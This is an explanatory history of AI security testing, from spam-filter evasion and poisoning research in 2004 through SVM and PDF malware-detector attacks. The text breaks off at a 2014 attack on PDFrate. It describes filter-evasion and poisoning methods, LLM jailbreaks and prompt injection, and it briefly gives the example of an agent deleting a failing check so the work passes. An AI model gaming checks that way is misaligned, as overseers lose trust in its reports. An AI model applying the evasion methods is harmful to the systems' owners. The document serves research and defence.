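# How security testing of AI systems developed, from spam filters in 2004 to legal requirements in 2026

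## What it means to test a machine-learning system for security

Security testing of a machine-learning system means checking whether it still does its job when someone tries to make it fail. The practice grew out of adversarial machine learning, a research field that *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates to 2004. Papers from 2004 and 2005 showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a filter while leaving it readable. Over the next two decades, the practice spread from academic papers to companies, government institutes and, by 2026, the law.

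### What a classifier learns, and what its accuracy measures

Most of the early work concerned classifiers, programs that learn to sort inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate mail, malware or harmless software, and stop sign or speed limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, divides the life of a model into two stages. In the training stage, a developer supplies examples with the right answers attached, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model to minimise the loss, a measure of its errors. In the deployment stage, the model receives new examples without answers.

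A simple spam filter shows the process. The training algorithm counts how often each word occurs in known spam and in known legitimate mail, then gives the word a positive weight if it is typical of spam and a negative weight if it is typical of legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a new message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. If "lottery" has a weight of +3, "winner" +2 and "agenda" −2, and the threshold is 4, a message containing "lottery" and "winner" scores 5 and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "agenda" at the bottom, the score falls to 3 and the filter lets the message through, although a person would still recognize it as spam.

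Before deploying the filter, the developer normally tests it on labelled messages that were not used in training and reports the share it classifies correctly. That share is a fair estimate of how the filter will do on mail resembling the sample. The estimate assumes that future mail will come from the same source as past mail, and a spammer has good reason to break this assumption. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a workshop paper with the same title as the NIST taxonomy, report substantial evidence that opponents often try to do so. They describe learning as a game in which the defender picks a learning algorithm and the attacker, who may know which one it is, then decides how to tamper with the training data, the later inputs, or both. Ordinary test data do not include the attacker's response.

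The gap is easy to state in symbols. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its correct label, L for the loss and E for the average over inputs. Ordinary testing estimates

E[ L(f(x), y) ].

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give as one common definition of robustness the quantity

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over every x′ for which D(x, x′) < ε.

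Here x′ is an altered version of x, D measures the distance between them, and ε is the largest change the attacker may make (in an image, for example, the most any one pixel may change). A few hundred or a thousand random samples are enough to estimate the average, but finding the maximum requires a search, and a search that stops too early gives a smaller loss than the true maximum.

Random testing is also poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a single failure. An attacker, however, searches for failures deliberately. On some tasks where models are more accurate than humans, small changes to the input can often reduce the models' accuracy to the level of random guessing.

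Choosing the more accurate of two models does not help either. Biggio and Roli point out that the less accurate model may perform better once attacks begin, and Vassilev and colleagues note that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse against adversaries. Researchers therefore separately report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack.

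### Threat models and kinds of attack

No system can withstand an attacker who can do anything, such as flip bits in the memory that holds the model's weights. A claim of security therefore needs a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For a malware detector, the threat model might be that the attacker wants a malicious file to pass as harmless, can submit files and see the verdicts but not the detector's code, and can change the file in any way that leaves it working.

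Carlini and colleagues defend the threat model on scientific as well as practical grounds, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attack that exceeds the stated limits may reveal something useful about the system, but it does not break the defence, which was never claimed to stop such attacks. The limits can be unrealistic. Much of the research on images lets the attacker make only tiny changes to pixels, a restriction few real attackers would follow. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a model that fails under such a narrow threat will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

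Attacks differ first in when they happen. Barreno and colleagues organised their 2006 taxonomy around this distinction. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model gives the wrong output, as when a spammer misspells "lottery". Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data. Huang and colleagues describe a poisoning attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker sends messages full of everyday words, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to block its owner's legitimate mail.

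Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's internals and can, for instance, calculate which change to an image will do the most damage. In a black-box test, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) sets up such a test, in which the attacker may query a defended web agent (a model that operates web pages for its user) for at most ten rounds. Many tests fall between white-box and black-box. Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker always knows something about the model, for example that an image classifier takes pixels as input.

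Security tests often assume that the attacker knows how the system works, though real attackers seldom do. This follows a principle of cryptography that Kerckhoffs stated in 1883: a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows its design. A defence that holds against a fully informed attacker will also hold against an uninformed one, but the reverse does not follow. A system can still legitimately depend on some secrets, such as an encryption key, which its owner can replace after a leak and an outsider cannot work out by querying the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires any convincing threat model to assume at least that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can send it queries. With this knowledge, the attacker can mount an adaptive attack, which is one designed against the particular defence under test.

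Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs play the adversary. For example, a company might pay outsiders to try to get forbidden answers out of its chatbot. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term from Cold War military simulations, in which red marked the enemy side, to cybersecurity. AI developers have since used it so broadly that its meaning is disputed.

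### Three questions under one name

"AI security testing" has covered three different questions. For spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers, testers asked whether an attacker could fool or corrupt the model. In this kind of testing, the attacker works against both the owner and the users, and a failure is a wrong answer from the model.

With language models, the user can be the adversary. A chatbot that gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent has not made an error in the sense that a classifier does, and more accurate instructions make the outcome worse. Testers therefore check whether a user can misuse the model. Developers train models to refuse such requests and add filters and account controls, known together as safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues write that the safeguards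 have themselves become a target for attack.

A security test can also check whether a model acts outside its task when nobody is attacking or misusing it. This matters especially for agents, which are programs that take their own actions toward a goal someone else has set. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make a failing software check pass, and the agent deletes the check. A threat model that describes only outsiders will miss this failure. The older field has no settled way to classify such cases. Vassilev and colleagues exclude from their taxonomy design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, but their glossary extends red-teaming to "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors".

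From the spam filters of 2004 to the agents of 2026, the ten cases shift from attackers who fool the model, to users who misuse it, to the conduct of the model itself. The earlier problems remain, and an agent that reads and answers its owner's email can have all three. A stranger can hide instructions in a message to divert the agent from its work, which is prompt injection. The owner can jailbreak the agent to obtain something its developer forbids. The agent may also forward a confidential file, with no prompting from either, because that seemed the quickest way to finish a task. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) regard jailbreaks and prompt injections as instances of the same problems that researchers had studied on image classifiers a decade earlier.

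### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A successful attack shows that a system is insecure under the threat model being tested, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the attack. If an attack fails, we learn only that this tester, with this budget, did not succeed, whereas a claim that the model is secure covers every attack the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of yet. Herley (2016) makes the general point in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure.

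Ordinary statistics offers little help in security testing. If 3,000 random trials produce no failure, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, provided that future inputs come from the same source as the trials. Future attacks don't meet that condition, because attackers can read about the attacks that failed and build on them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two tests of filters that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to stop jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first, the company invited outsiders to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would draw detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for one. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task, and none succeeded.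 The second was a public demonstration with eight questions, which opened in February 2025. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

The two results are not directly comparable. The demonstration used an updated system and fewer questions, and an automatic grader gave participants immediate feedback that a real attacker would not get. Anthropic adds that in normal operation it could have watched for suspicious users and repaired the filters, which it left unchanged during the demonstration. So the demonstration does not refute the first result. But if it had lasted only five days, it would have recorded no failures by the same filters.

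An attack often fails because it does not suit the system being tested. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of the malicious samples. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity, but Biggio and Roli explain that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. An attack built for nonlinear classifiers soon defeated them, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it against PDF detectors. The same problem has appeared in tests of language models. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 recent defences, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero.

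One cause is the work involved. Vassilev and colleagues argue that those who propose a defence should also try to break it. They admit that this is difficult and slow, so new defences often look very strong and then fall to an unforeseen kind of attack. Another cause is that inventors who have spent months on a defence want it to hold. Carlini and colleagues ask them to change their mindset at that point and try to break it.

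Mathematical proof would avoid this difficulty, at least within the limits of the threat model. But the widely used learning algorithms have no general proof of security, and formal verification, which engineers use in avionics and cryptography, is expensive and does not yet scale to large models. Some theoretical results are also discouraging. Vassilev and colleagues cite one according to which, if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it.

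Failed attacks still provide some evidence of security. If a strong, well-informed adversary cannot make a system misbehave, that is good evidence that it will not misbehave by chance. Testing before release can also close off the easier attacks, so that breaking the system takes more effort than most attackers will make. How much credit this deserves is disputable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* treats a defence that takes ten seconds to break as no more robust than one that takes one second. This seems right for a researcher who wants to know whether a defence works at all. But a company or government may reasonably care whether an attack takes an afternoon or half a year. For that purpose a failed attack is informative, provided that the testers disclose how much they knew, how long they tried and whether they designed the attack for that system.

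The ten cases differ in their answers to four questions. The first is who the adversary is, which may be a spammer, a curious user, a hostile state or the model itself. The second is what counts as failure, and whether one bad answer is enough or a certain percentage of answers must be bad. The third is who does the testing, which matters because a developer, an academic and a government institute have different access to the model and different reasons to welcome a good result. The fourth is what a failure leads to, which may be a rival's paper, a repair, a delayed release, a legal penalty or nothing.

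## Spam filters and the first threat models, 2004 to 2010

In January 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who worked on the spam filter POPFile, told a conference at MIT how he had used one learning filter to find the words that defeat another. POPFile was a Bayesian filter, which estimated from past mail how strongly each word pointed to spam. Such filters usually learned from their own user's mail, which their supporters thought protected them. The programmer Paul Graham, who had done much to popularise them, argued in 2002 that to get past such a filter a spammer would have to add words unusually common in one recipient's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends, and could not find out what those words were. Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that his filter was still catching more than 99.7% of spam.

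Graham-Cumming tested this argument with two attacks, later described in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). In one, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the other, he sent a single user 10,000 messages with random words and a web bug in each. A web bug is an image that the mail program fetches from the sender's server when the user opens the message, so the sender learns that the message arrived. Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter on the added words using this feedback, then used it to find a small set of words that would get a spam message past the first filter.

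Both attacks added words to spam, and the large difference in their results came from the feedback. Graham-Cumming considered the successful attack impractical because it took 10,000 messages to reach one person and failed if the mail program did not load remote images. A member of a Python mailing list suggested collecting words from the target's public web pages and posts. Graham-Cumming (2004) replied, in *spam classification breaker*, that he had tried this. His filter treated about 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own email address as purely legitimate. The method worked less well than the web bugs, but it was easier and needed no feedback.

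Results also varied from filter to filter. Wittel and Wu reported in 2004 that adding random words to spam did not get it past a filter called CRM-114, but adding 100 per message defeated SpamBayes. Fifty were enough if they were common English words. Critics replied that the test messages had almost no header information, which real filters rely on heavily.

### Filtering as a game with costs

Spammers cannot change their messages without limit, because a message that no longer advertises anything is useless to them. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues made this the basis of a mathematical model in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), which treats filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, and it loses more by blocking a legitimate message than by letting spam through. The adversary gains from each spam message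 that gets through, minus a penalty for each change made to it. Its best move is therefore to find the change with the smallest penalty that gets the message accepted, and to make it only if the penalty is less than the value of delivering the message.

The filter in their model was naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence. A word's weight is roughly the logarithm of how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, so a word found in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail gets a weight of about 3. Naive Bayes adds up these weights, which makes it a linear filter. Here is a small one with five words:

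| Word | Weight | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| mortgage | +4 | 8 |
| free | +3 | 4 |
| conference | −3 | 10 |
| lunch | −2 | 5 |
| Bob | −1 | 3 |

Suppose the filter blocks every message with a total above 4. A message containing "mortgage" and "free" scores 7, so the filter blocks it. The spammer needs both words to sell the product, so the only option is to add other words that lower the score by at least 3 in total. If the spammer wants to add as few words as possible, the best choice is "conference", which brings the score down to 4 by itself. If the spammer wants to add as few letters as possible, "lunch" and "Bob" are better, because together they lower the score by the same amount with 8 letters instead of 10. If getting the message delivered isn't worth adding eight letters, the spammer does best to leave it unchanged.

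When all words cost the same, the spammer can simply add them in order, starting with the most negative weight. With unequal costs the problem becomes much harder, and Dalvi and colleagues used an approximate method to solve it. (For models whose score is not a simple sum of weights, later researchers found good changes by following the gradient, the direction in which the score falls fastest.)

The researchers tested the attack on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each, the filter missed all 481.

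Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the attack. For each incoming message, it identifies the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that message and adds up their probabilities. A harmless-looking message with a suspicious set of good words can therefore count as likely spam. The new filter missed 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. In a version of the game where the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

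These results depend on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, nobody has tampered with the training data, and the spammer believes that the filter is still the ordinary one. The filter is therefore always one step ahead, and the 93 comes from a test against exactly the spammer the filter was designed for. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides continue for more rounds, with the spammer still treating the filter as naive Bayes, the game in which the spammer adds words never settled. Good words that the spammer used became suspicious, the spammer dropped them, and they became good words again. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) also point out in *The security of machine learning* that if the expected attack does not come, the new filter misjudges some messages that the ordinary one would have classified correctly.

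### How many queries an attacker needs

In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. Their black-box attacker knows which features the filter looks at, such as which words it counts, and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. Lowd and Meek asked how many queries this attacker would need to find the message it most prefers among those that get through.

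An attacker can't try every message, since even 1,000 words can be combined in 2^1000 ways. Lowd and Meek proved that, with a few minor restrictions, an attacker can succeed against a linear filter with a number of queries that grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Their proof assumes that each change to a message carries a penalty for the attacker and that these penalties add up.

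The filter above shows why an attacker can easily learn how to evade a linear filter. Suppose the attacker does not know the weights but has discovered that "mortgage free lunch", which scores 5, is still blocked. The message is so close to the threshold that adding any word with a weight of −1 or lower will get it through. The attacker can add one word from a dictionary, note the verdict, remove the word and try the next. Every word that changes the verdict is a good word, and testing a dictionary of 10,000 words takes 10,000 queries.

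Lowd and Meek tested such "good word" attacks on spam filters in another paper that year, which Graham-Cumming summarises. Random and common words did not get spam past a naive Bayes filter, and random words even made the filter more accurate. Words more typical of legitimate mail than of spam did work, and two attacks that used feedback from the filter were very effective. Regular retraining worked against all these attacks, even when the new training data included the attackers' messages. A mail system can also cut off the feedback by not loading remote images and not returning error messages to unknown senders.

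### A taxonomy with three axes

By 2006 researchers had attacked spam filters, network intrusion detectors and virus detectors, each with their own vocabulary. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed to classify all such attacks by three properties:

- Influence: a causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished model.
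- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular input or a small set of them, while an indiscriminate attack can succeed with any of a broad class. The authors treat this as a continuous scale.
- Violation: an integrity attack gets hostile inputs accepted as harmless, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

Causative attacks are poisoning attacks in the terms used earlier, and evasion attacks are exploratory attacks on integrity. The three properties are independent, which gives eight combinations. The 2006 paper took its examples from intrusion detection, and the authors added spam examples in 2010. The table follows those examples, with a competitor's bid as the message to block:

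| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: the user loses legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Send harmless messages containing the words of one planned spam, so that the filter learns to accept it | Send spam containing a competitor's name and products, so that the filter learns to block its bid |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Do this for a campaign with many variants, any of which will do | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
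| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message with synonyms or good words | Put one person's address on a spam campaign as the sender, so that error messages and angry replies bury that person's mail |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Try many different spam messages until one gets through | Do the same to any of the inboxes in an organisation |

The attack in the top left cell is the least obvious. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" can first send an innocent message that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that only checks which words are present treats them identically. Training it to accept the innocent message therefore also trains it to accept the advertisement. The spammer has to get the filter to train on the innocent message before the campaign begins.

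The two exploratory attacks on availability hardly involve machine learning, since the replies that flood the inbox are not spam and the filter may be right to accept them. Barreno and colleagues found few published attacks of this kind on the learning part of a system. They suspect that an attacker who cannot influence the training has easier ways to cause disruption.

A filter that catches every disguised spam message may still be easy to poison by corrupting its training data. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that if testers measured performance under only one attack, adversaries would devise others.

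### A bound on the attacker's effort

One solution is to prove how much work any attack must take. Barreno and colleagues did so for a simple outlier detector, a program that learns what normal data look like and reports everything else as an anomaly. Their detector represents each event, such as a network connection, as a point in space. It draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training points and accepts any point inside. It periodically retrains, adding only points it has accepted.

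The attacker wants to move the sphere until it covers an intrusion currently outside it. The best strategy is to submit points on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the intrusion. The detector accepts these points, and its average moves toward the intrusion.

Each step is smaller than the last. If the detector has n training points, a new point on the edge moves the average by 1/(n+1) of a radius. An attacker who starts against N legitimate points and adds M points, one per round of retraining, moves the sphere by

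1/(N+1) + 1/(N+2) + … + 1/(N+M)

radii, and this sum is always smaller than the natural logarithm of (N+M)/N. To move the sphere by D radii, the attacker therefore needs

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

points. Against 1,000 legitimate points, moving the sphere by one radius takes at least 1,719 attack points, and moving it by three radii takes at least 19,086. An attacker in a hurry needs still more. In a simpler version of the model without any legitimate data, the bound for moving the sphere three radii is 27 points if the attacker has only four rounds, and it falls to about 7 as the number of rounds grows.

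The attacker in this proof knows the algorithm, the features and the current position of the sphere, and supplies every new training point. Real attackers know less and must compete with normal traffic, which makes their task harder, so the bound holds for them too. The assumptions about the detector are more restrictive, because it must keep its radius fixed and train only on data it has accepted. This detector was chosen for ease of analysis rather than for practical use, and the bound does not apply to a spam filter that counts words. Even for this detector, the bound guarantees little protection when the attacker's target lies close to the sphere's edge, since moving the sphere by a tenth of its radius may take only 106 points.

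Kearns and Li proved a broader result in 1993: a learner cannot in general keep its error rate below ε if an attacker controls a fraction ε/(1+ε) or more of the training data. For an error rate of 1%, that is just under 1% of the data. This is a worst-case limit, so it does not show how badly a filter in actual use would do.

### What changed in 2010

The 2010 version of the taxonomy kept the three axes but changed the definition of an availability attack. In 2006, the term covered attacks that caused enough errors of either kind, false positives or false negatives. In 2010, it usually meant attacks that caused false positives, which are harmless inputs that the system blocks. For a spam filter, integrity attacks now corresponded to missed spam and availability attacks to blocked legitimate mail, and a tester can measure these two error rates separately.

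The paper also linked the taxonomy to a game between defender and attacker. The influence axis determines whether the attacker can tamper with the training data, and the other two axes determine which errors harm the defender most. Unlike in Dalvi and colleagues' game, the attacker can respond to the filter the defender actually trained.

Barreno and colleagues also studied SpamBayes in detail and used the three axes to survey the published attacks. Official taxonomies later took over the role of such surveys. As is usual in security research, Barreno and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the training algorithm and often part of the training data.

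### Poisoning SpamBayes

Graham-Cumming concluded in 2006 that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat. His own experiment supported this. He tried to weaken a filter by sending it spam messages that each contained a single random eight-letter word, and he needed 341,700 of them to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages through.

Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, reached a more worrying result with 101 messages. Their attacker wanted SpamBayes to block legitimate mail, until its owner lost patience and switched it off. (Stern, Mason and Shepherd had tried a similar attack in 2004, adding common English words to spam. In one of their tests, the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%.)

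Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation retrains SpamBayes regularly, for example weekly, on the mail it has received. They also assumed that the attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the header, and that the organisation always labels the attacker's messages as spam. Because these labels are correct, careful labelling does not stop the attack.

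The damage comes from the way SpamBayes scores each word, which is to compare the share of spam containing it with the share of legitimate mail containing it. Scores run from 0 for legitimate to 1 for spam. If a filter is trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, a word that occurs in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages scores 5/(5+50), or about 0.09, before some smoothing. If the attacker sends 101 spam messages that all contain the word, its score rises to about 0.68. Most useful words are rare enough to be shifted this way, and a single long message can contain tens of thousands of them.

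The experiments used the TREC 2005 collection of 92,189 emails, based on mail from the energy company Enron. The main training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. The attack messages contained either an English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings found in real messages.

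The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that when Usenet attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as the original messages combined. An administrator who checked message sizes might notice that. The researchers thought an attacker could adapt to such checks, but they did not test this.

They also tried a focused attack, in which the attacker wants to block one message, such as a competitor's bid, and guesses some of the words it will contain. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the target messages. Each run used only 20 targets, so this percentage is less certain than the results for the dictionary attacks.

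### Rejecting harmful training messages

The same researchers proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Before adding a message to the training data, RONI trains one filter with the message and one without, and compares them on messages that are already labelled. If the message makes the results clearly worse, RONI rejects it. In a small first trial, RONI rejected every dictionary attack message and none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

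Barreno and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale in 2010, with training sets of about 1,000 messages. When 1% of the messages came from the Usenet attack, SpamBayes recognised only 47% of legitimate mail. RONI again caught all the attack messages, which brought the figure back to 95%, but this time it also rejected about 3% of harmless training messages. Without an attack, RONI lowered the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes recognised from 97% to 95%, but raised the share of spam it caught from 80% to 87%. Apparently, training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate overall.

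Testing every message in this way made training about a hundred times slower in an unoptimised implementation. RONI may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they look unlike earlier spam, so the filter would learn to recognise the new kind more slowly. RONI also needs a set of earlier messages that the attacker has not corrupted.

The focused attack got past RONI most of the time because it harms a message that has not yet arrived, whereas a dictionary attack harms so many messages that some of the damage shows up in the comparison. Even when the attacker had guessed every word of the target message, RONI removed only 25% of the attack messages, and SpamBayes recognised just 21% of the targets as legitimate.

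## Malware detectors and the security evaluation curve, 2012 to 2014

Dalvi and colleagues counted missed spam, Lowd and Meek counted queries, and Nelson and colleagues measured the harm to legitimate mail. Each group had devised a test for its own attack, which gave little guidance to someone developing, for instance, a malware detector. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), at the University of Cagliari, set out to supply a general procedure. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published online in 2013, they ask designers to simulate attacks on a classifier before deploying it.

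Designers can instead wait for real attacks and respond to them. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives image spam as an example. In 2006 spammers began sending their text as pictures, which text-only filters could not check. Filter designers added software that recognises letters in images, and spammers distorted the pictures until that software failed. The designers then trained classifiers on visual features. Image spam later declined, perhaps because of these classifiers or because pictures took more resources to make and send.

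### Plotting performance against attack strength

The procedure begins with a threat model. The designer first states the attacker's goal as a quantity to maximise, such as the share of malicious files that pass as harmless. The possible goals follow the 2006 taxonomy, extended to cover theft of confidential information. Next, the designer states what the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained model's parameters and its verdicts on submitted inputs. Finally, the designer states the attacker's capability, which covers whether the attacker can change training data or only later inputs, how many samples they can change, and which features they can alter and by how much.

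The designer uses these assumptions to work out the attacker's best move, applies it to the test data (or the training data, for a poisoning attack) and measures the classifier's performance. The designer then repeats this, allowing the attacker larger and larger changes. A plot of the results against the size of the allowed change is called a security evaluation curve. Its first point, at zero change, is the ordinary test result. In the notation used earlier, the curve covers a range of values of ε instead of one.

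Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on 20,000 emails, half for training and half for testing. Their attacker knew every weight in the filter and could add good words or misspell bad ones, up to a fixed number of changes per message. They compared eight filters, one for each combination of two linear learning algorithms and four vocabulary sizes. Without an attack, the two algorithms performed very similarly. Once the attacker could change 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter, all the spam got through.

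An invented example shows how a curve can affect the choice between two malware detectors. Both raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files, and the attacker can add keywords to a malicious file:

| Keywords added | Malware caught by detector A | Malware caught by detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 96% |
| 5 | 78% | 93% |
| 10 | 45% | 88% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 50 | 0% | 52% |

An ordinary test covers only the top row, where detector A is better because it misses one malicious file in 100 while B misses four. With five added keywords, A misses more than three times as many files as B, and with 50 it catches nothing. The right choice depends on how many attackers will adapt. If some attackers add ten keywords and the rest add none, B catches more malware overall once about 7% of malicious files come from those who add keywords.

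To get a lower limit on performance under attack, testers often assume the attacker has perfect knowledge. The limit is valid only if the simulation finds the attacker's best attack. For a linear classifier, sorting the weights is enough to find it, but for other classifiers the search may stop before reaching it.

### Poisoning with a single point

An attack's strength can also be measured by the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) studied this in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. The support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that was popular in security work, separates two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them, while tolerating some training examples on the wrong side. Only the examples inside the gap, at its edge or on the wrong side determine where the boundary lies.

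The attacker wants to add the training point that causes the greatest loss on a separate sample. This involves two optimisations, one inside the other. The inner one finds the SVM's best boundary for the training data, including the attacker's point. The outer one searches for the point whose resulting boundary causes the greatest loss. The attacker can't solve the outer problem separately from the inner one, because every change to the point also changes the boundary.

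Biggio, Nelson and Laskov solved the two problems together in small steps. Their algorithm copies an example from one class, gives the copy the other class's label and retrains the SVM. It then calculates how slightly changing the copy would shift the boundary, and how that shift would affect the loss. It changes the copy in the direction that increases the loss fastest, retrains, and repeats until the loss stops rising. The calculation works because the boundary moves smoothly as long as the same training examples determine it.

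Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on images of handwritten digits, using SVMs trained on 100 images each to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they describe in detail, adding one image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. The algorithm altered the mislabelled images to look more like their false labels, for example by straightening the foot of a 7 until it resembled a 1. Mislabelling an image without altering it did much less harm. The error kept growing as they added more images, although the results varied widely between runs because the training sets were so small.

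The attack matters for malware detection because developers often collect samples from public repositories and honeypots (decoy computers that invite attack), and an attacker can leave files in both. But the attacker in the experiment also knew the training data and chose the label of the added point, neither of which the dictionary attack on SpamBayes required. The researchers concede that knowing the training data is usually unrealistic.

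### Evading PDF malware detectors

A PDF file consists of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts, and keywords in the file give their types. Some malware detectors count these keywords and learn which counts are typical of malicious files. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) tested such detectors on 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, with about 100 keywords as features.

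Removing an object can break the file and the malicious code in it. Adding one is easy, because the format lets anyone append a new version to an existing file. The attacker in the test could therefore raise keyword counts but never lower them, and could add at most 50 keywords in total. If g is the detector's score, with positive values for malware, x⁰ the original keyword counts and x the altered ones, the attacker's problem is to

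minimise g(x), subject to x ≥ x⁰ and Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) ≤ d,

where d is the number of keywords the attacker may add. The attack starts from the original file, calculates the gradient of the score and adds the keyword that lowers the score fastest among the changes that the format allows. It then recalculates the gradient and continues. It doesn't stop when the score falls below zero, because the designer could catch a file just under the threshold by adjusting the threshold slightly.

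A linear SVM's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack keeps adding the same keyword. This was usually "/Linearized", which is common in legitimate files. Suppose a file scores 3 and each copy of this keyword lowers the score by 0.5. Seven copies lower it to −0.5, and the attacker can use the remaining additions to lower it further. In the experiment, five to ten additions almost always got malware past the linear SVM. Evading a nonlinear SVM, which scores a file by its similarity to individual training files, took more additions.

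Neural networks at first seemed much more robust. In some regions their score hardly changed, so the attack had no direction to follow and stopped after a few steps for most malicious files. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attacker's objective that rewards similarity to known harmless files. With this mimicry term, the attack could cross the flat regions and evaded the neural networks much more often. Testing with only the plain gradient attack would therefore have overestimated their robustness. Against linear SVMs, the mimicry term made the attack less efficient because it led to a less direct route.

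All these results came from attacks with perfect knowledge. In the limited-knowledge test, the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, but not its parameters or training data. The attacker submitted 100 files to the detector, trained a substitute model on the verdicts and used the substitute's gradient to alter the malware. Without the mimicry term, this attack succeeded only slightly less often than the one with perfect knowledge.

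The curves are less precise than they look. Biggio and colleagues set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files, which in a test set of about 250 such files is roughly one file. They also drew the attacker's 100 files from the same collection as the detector's training data, and a real attacker may not have such a good match. A test on images of digits showed that the altered input need not resemble the class that the classifier takes it for: an SVM accepted a changed 3 as a 7 although it looked little like one. (Szegedy and colleagues reported later in 2013 that deep neural networks misjudge images after changes too small to notice.)

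### PDFrate, a detector in use

PDFrate was a research system that anyone could use online. It extracted 202 features from a submitted PDF. Each of 1,000 decision trees then applied a sequence of simple tests to those features and classified the file as malicious or benign. The score was the share of trees that classified it as malicious. In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov, who had both worked on the 2013 evasion attack, attacked the deployed service in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*.

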